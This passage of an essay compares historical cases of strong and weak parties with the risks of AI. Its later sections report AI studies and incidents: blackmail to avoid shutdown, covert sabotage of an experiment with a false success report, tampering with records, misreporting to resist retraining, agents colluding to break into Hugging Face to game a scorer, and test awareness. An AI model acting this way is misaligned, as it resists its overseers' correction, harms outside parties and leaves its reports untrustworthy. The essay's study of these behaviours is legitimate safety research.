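The people of North Sentinel, an Indian island about ten kilometres wide in the Andaman Sea, are among the most isolated in the world. AFP's *Inde* (2026) puts their number at 50 to 150. Government teams visited occasionally from 1986 to 2004, sometimes with coconuts as gifts, but India now keeps everyone away. Adevărul's *Avertismentul antropologului care a contactat un trib izolat din India* describes an exclusion zone extending five kilometres out to sea and a policy known as "eyes on, hands off".

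Resistance by the people of North Sentinel Island only partly explains why outsiders leave them alone. They killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, with arrows in 2018, which would discourage most visitors. But arrows couldn't stop the Indian army, which could reach the island by boat from the main Andaman island in about two hours.

Law matters because it restrains people who don't share the Indian government's concern for the islanders. In 2025 an American who wanted to be a YouTube star landed on North Sentinel Island and left a coconut and a can of fizzy drink on the beach. He spent 25 days in prison before India deported him. But India wrote the law and could repeal it, so the law still depends on the government's concern, much of which is about disease. The campaign group Survival International says that contact with outsiders reduced the populations of Andamanese peoples by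 as much as 99%.

North Sentinel's low value also makes it easy to leave alone. India has started work on a port, an airport and housing on Great Nicobar, in the same archipelago, although other Indigenous people live there. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the researcher Manish Chandi warns that large developments, illegal fishing and misinformed welfare policies threaten the archipelago's tribes. Because India strictly protects North Sentinel but develops Great Nicobar, the most likely explanation for its restraint is moderate concern for the tribes combined with very little to gain from North Sentinel.

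Even this protection requires constant work. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in the government visits, thinks isolation can't last now that people compete to land on the island. He wants India to resume organised contact. An AI that decided to leave people alone might likewise have to keep other AIs away from them, and it would still be deciding their future without their consent.

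### Partnerships between species

In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and usually ignore the young ones, which they could easily eat. The wolves come to hunt rodents, and they succeed in about two-thirds of attempts among the monkeys, compared with a quarter when alone. A wolf that attacked an infant would risk losing this advantage, because the adult monkeys can drive it away. The monkeys may also benefit if the wolves deter other predators.

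Plants and bees can't threaten or negotiate, but they can be useful to people. People could destroy most honeybee colonies, yet they breed and protect them because bees pollinate crops and make honey. They protect wild bees less and often plough up their habitat.

Domesticated animals show more clearly that a species can be needed and still have no control. Mohseni cites research that treats domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains great influence over the other's reproduction and care. People keep more than 20 billion chickens, so the species is very successful by population, but they kill most chickens raised for meat when the birds are only weeks old.

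Mohseni gives two reasons why very unequal partnerships last. The stronger partner may still need the weaker one, or it may control the weaker one's reproduction and keep it on the stronger partner's terms. Both reasons apply to mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells. They descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them.

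*Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in the gut of chinchillas, no longer has a mitochondrion. Its ancestors got their energy in other ways but still relied on the mitochondrion to help make clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. They then acquired bacterial genes for making these clusters elsewhere in the cell. This made the mitochondrion dispensable, and the lineage eventually lost it.

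American horses and mules lost their main jobs much faster. Their number on farms fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, a drop of 88%, or about 4.7% a year, as tractors, cars and lorries took over most of their work. Owners bred fewer and sold many for slaughter because animals that no longer earned their feed were an expense. This happened without any organised campaign against horses. The United States still has several million horses, largely because people are fond of them and enjoy riding and racing them, but people decide how many to keep and what to do with them.

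### Need, cost and concern

In the following table, "taking" means seizing what the weaker party had or ending a relationship it depended on. The entries are simplified, especially those for human societies, whose members often disagreed.

| Case | Did the strong party need the weak one? | What did taking cost the strong party? | Did it care? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1790–1840 | Mostly no, it wanted land | A lot for settlers | A little | Many treaties, some under threat |
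| United States after the Civil War | No | Less for settlers, because the army fought | Very little | War and reservations |
| Acadians and Mi'kmaq | Yes, for furs | A lot for the Acadians | Somewhat | More than a century of peace |
| Colonies deadly to Europeans | Yes, for labour and taxes | Too many lives to replace local people | Very little | Conquest and extraction |
| North Sentinel | No | Very little for India | Yes | Isolation under police protection |
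| Wolves and young geladas | Yes, for better hunting | Loss of access to the herd | No | Tolerance |
| People and honeybees | Yes, for pollination and honey | Smaller harvests | A little | Breeding and protection |
| People and livestock | Yes, for food | Loss of future food | Somewhat | Large numbers under human control |
| People and workhorses after 1915 | Much less than before | Very little | Somewhat | An 88% decline |
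| *Monocercomonoides* and its mitochondrion | No, after it gained new genes | Nothing essential | No | Loss of the mitochondrion |

Many weaker parties survived because stronger ones needed them, but being needed did not always keep them free. Colonists needed both the Mi'kmaq in Acadia and Africans in the Belgian Congo, but they oppressed the Africans while the Mi'kmaq stayed free. This was largely because the Mi'kmaq could move, fight or stop supplying furs, and the Acadian settlers had nobody to fight for them. Some plants have leverage over the bacteria in their roots because they can give less oxygen to those that fail to supply nitrogen. People would need similar leverage over an AI.

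Concern for the weaker group made the clearest difference on North Sentinel, where India needed nothing from the islanders and had little to fear from them. It protected people much less where land was valuable. These cases give some reason to hope that an AI with slight concern for people would spare them if doing so took few of its resources, but little reason to hope that an indifferent AI would do the same.

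### Why the cases may mislead about AI

All the human groups had similar bodies. Europeans stayed out of parts of Africa because they caught malaria and yellow fever, which wouldn't affect a machine. Acadians could marry Mi'kmaq, and Indian officials can imagine being islanders. An AI might have no such sympathy. But shared biology also made humans compete for the same farmland and water, whereas an AI might be content with deserts or space for longer than any settler was.

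The difference in power was also smaller in the human cases than it would be with a superintelligence. The US army fought the Plains peoples for about 25 years after the Civil War, and settlers couldn't make thousands of copies of their best soldier. The difference is larger in some of the biological cases, but horses couldn't foresee the tractor. While AI still needs people, they can prepare for a time when it doesn't. None of the cases combines so large a difference in power with a weaker party that can plan that far ahead.

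The choice of cases can push the conclusion in either direction. Humans leave most species alone if plankton and jellyfish are counted, but few of those species live on land that people want. A sample of only colonial wars would contain almost nothing except conquest, although several of those wars were part of the same European expansion and aren't independent evidence. North Sentinel is famous partly because it is unusual. Some Awá people in Brazil also live in voluntary isolation, and Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) describes the Awá as the most threatened group on the planet. A fairer comparison would start with every case in which a strong party wanted the land or resources that a weaker one lived on, including cases in which the weaker party disappeared and left few records.

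## How current AI systems act when their aims conflict with people's

Historical cases concern humans and other living things, but researchers can study AI directly by putting current systems in situations where their instructions or trained values conflict with what someone wants. People can still switch these systems off, so the results mostly show how AI behaves when it is the weaker party.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

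In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does harm to pursue a goal or protect itself. The Decoder reports that the company tested 16 leading models from several developers as email agents in simulated businesses, where they could read sensitive company data and send messages without human oversight. In the best-known scenario, an agent learned from emails that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown, although nobody had told it to do anything malicious.

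According to Anthropic, Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. The Jerusalem Post reports that this behaviour was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, and that other developers' models behaved similarly.

The blackmail scenario is an extreme case even in theory. In Saklakov's model, an AI that is certain to be shut down after the current step gets one step's reward if it submits. With a discount factor of 0.99, a successful escape is worth 99 steps' reward, so the AI should try to escape whenever its chance of success is above about 1%, provided that trying carries no other penalty. A high rate of blackmail under these conditions is weak evidence of how an AI would act if it had a tolerable alternative.

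Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute object more broadly to studies of AI scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unwittingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The blackmail study's supplementary material acknowledges that its scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result therefore shows that models can resort to blackmail, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

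Summerfield and colleagues also think that a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would be alarmed. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down may be wavering in the same way.

Blackmail does the same damage if the AI is only playing a part, as The Next Web (2026) points out, but an AI that is playing a part may stop when the story changes. There is evidence that Claude was doing something like this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction about AI often does. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved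 quite often under its own name. Most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools.

If this explanation is right, the blackmail came more from imitation than from a calculation about survival. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail entirely in this test.

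*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that researchers should track real incidents because staged ones are unrealistic. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident that resembles the blackmail test. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

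### Newer models in newer conflicts

Lynch and colleagues also tested models from six developers in new scenarios. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment that it believes would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader overrules the objection and restricts where the agent can post. In another, the founder of a failed company asks an agent to help him close it down, which involves hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each model did something unauthorised or harmful.

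| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records to hide the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In one run, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It then changed a file so that the experiment would appear to run normally but have no effect, and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions.

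The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that secretly sabotaged 14% of such experiments would have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none of 20.

The agent failed by overriding the people in charge in the laboratory scenario, and by obeying the man in charge and harming others in the failed company. Grok interfered with the experiment in three runs but tampered with the founder's records in 19. An AI can therefore do whatever its user asks without cooperating with people in general. GPT-5.5 failed in both ways in the company scenario. In some runs it helped the founder hide the payment, and in at least one it ignored his order to stop and warned the investors from his laptop.

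A third experiment tested whether models would misreport facts to protect values they had learned. Each model read transcripts in which Claude had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The model then had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no, but the researchers told the model that transcripts marked "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse.

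Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. That fell to 28% when the researchers left out the sentence about training, and to 17% when they said that the wrong answer would discourage refusals. Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3% when they reversed the consequence. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, mostly because it then declined to give either answer. Some models still gave wrong answers even when they had an explicit option to decline.

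Other developers' models gave the wrong answer between 1% and 14% of the time, but the researchers had chosen subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that an AI would resist changes to its goals, and these results are some of the clearest evidence of something similar in current systems. However, the models were defending moral values that their developer had deliberately taught them, rather than acting out of indifference to people, and many readers will sympathise with them. But a system with worse values could mislead its overseers in the same way.

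### Strategic games and simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises prisoner's dilemma tournaments that Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros reported in 2025. The same players met repeatedly and could respond to each other's earlier moves. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, so they did very badly against hostile opponents. Claude adapted more flexibly. In their written reasoning, the models referred to how long the game was likely to last. Patience and repeated trade in Salib and Goldstein's proposal also depend on how long the interaction is likely to last.

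Payne cites research on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. The AI systems in that research negotiated well but were also prone to deception.

In his own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each side then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

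| Model | Actions that matched the announcement | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 64% | 14%, all through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 7% |

Claude played a leader in a game about conflict. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually went further than it had announced. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to act against people. But the game allowed bluffing, and human players bluff in such games too.

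The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them. Their mildest action, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of their choices. When they de-escalated, they reduced the violence without giving anything up. A player that never concedes will miss many deals that both sides would prefer to war.

The game's design may be partly responsible. Every game had a winner, decided by knockout or by the final balance between the two sides, so a compromise couldn't count as a success for both. The models were also playing the role of countries and had no stake of their own in the result. Still, Payne found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, which suggests that deterrence may not work well for keeping the peace between AI systems.

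Behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of these games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Its opponents had often taken its earlier restraint for weakness. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, but the games without deadlines were a very poor guide to how the model would act with one. Payne also cites an earlier study of a crisis between the United States and China in which language models were more aggressive than human experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

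### Leaving a conversation

No model in the nuclear games chose to withdraw, but some models do leave conversations when they can. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) gave models three ways to leave: using a special tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question about whether they wanted to leave. In continuations of real conversations, models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. After adjusting for false positives in the third method, the paper estimated a rate of between 0.06% and 7% in real use.

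The highest of these estimates is more than 100 times the lowest, and the wording of the prompt also made a large difference, so the experiment doesn't show a stable preference for leaving. In up to 13% of the continuations, the model left without having refused anything, so leaving wasn't just another form of refusal. Prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training made it refuse less often and leave more often.

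Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that these models could end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company developed the feature mainly as part of exploring whether AI systems might have welfare that matters, though it remains highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, Claude is meant to end a conversation only after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. For The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into leaving, but it kept chatting.

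Claude's ability to end abusive chats is very weak evidence that an AI would leave humanity alone. A model gives up nothing useful by ending a chat, whereas an AI that left Earth alone would give up land, energy and factories. Claude also stays on its developer's computers and keeps answering other people. The user can start a new chat immediately, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Lets Claude Opus 4 Models End Abusive Chats in Rare Cases*. Claude's developer also approved this choice in advance, so ending a chat involves no conflict with the people in control.

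A more relevant experiment would give an agent a difficult goal and access to other people's property, then test whether the agent left the property alone even when using it might help. Nobody planned such an experiment on a large scale, but something close to it happened in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why they did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

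OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises in exploiting flaws in software. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents given those began looking for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 eventually communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

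The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. METR used an AI system to analyse 100 of the attackers, and it classified this as the primary motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the answers they had to submit, but they believed that a scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. They attacked a real company partly because they misunderstood how they were being tested.

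The agents broke into Hugging Face because it might have had something useful, not because they were hostile to it. In the theoretical arguments, an indifferent AI takes what people own for a similar reason. The analysis also found that 66 of the 100 had a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login details. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour. But the agents were trying to pass an exercise that people had set them, and METR didn't investigate whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

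Self-preservation was less prominent than the theory might suggest. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, or even end their runs, because the results would help the others. This can be rational if an agent values the group's success or thinks its own attempt has already failed. Such cooperation is a problem for proposals that rely on AI systems to restrain one another. Thompson's market for theft, for example, protects people only if the AIs compete. These agents were copies of a few similar models with similar tasks, so systems from rival developers might find it harder to work together.

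Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher, which it considered social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

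The agents put a great deal of effort into falsifying records of their actions, but nearly always to deceive the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. But its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading, so they may have missed more serious deception. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

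Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

### Recognised tests and unfamiliar situations

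Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret if the model can detect the test. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios and two related ones. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explains that the model often identified the scenarios as tests, and that the company didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in a real crisis. Haiku 4.5 is also the first of the models with perfect scores on blackmail. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that awareness of the test partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

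A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic developed a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. In cases where Claude chose not to blackmail anyone and expressed no suspicion, the technique still produced phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

The size of the distortion depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour. Suppose a model would blackmail someone in 20% of real conflicts but never when it suspected a test, and that it suspected 90% of tests:

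measured rate of blackmail = 0.1 × 20% = 2%

These invented numbers illustrate how a test could make a model look ten times safer than it is. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes it is in a story may behave worse than it would in reality. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the laboratory scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they knew they were being evaluated.

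A developer can train a model to score better on a test without improving its behaviour much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got equally good results with far less data by training the model to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. That model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

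A model trained on scenarios like the tests can do well on them and still misbehave in other situations. Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from those it had trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. A new model also does not always improve on the last in every respect. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour.

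No current AI system has been in the situation that matters most for a superintelligence, in which people could no longer stop it. Developers can describe such a situation in a prompt, but they can't safely create it. They could test whether a model misbehaves more when it is less likely to be caught, by giving it the same conflict many times and changing only the strength of the supervision. If misconduct rose steadily as supervision weakened, good behaviour under close supervision would be a poor guide to what a much stronger AI would do. If misconduct stayed low in realistic trials, even as models became more capable, there would be better reason to think that their restraint didn't depend on people's ability to stop them.
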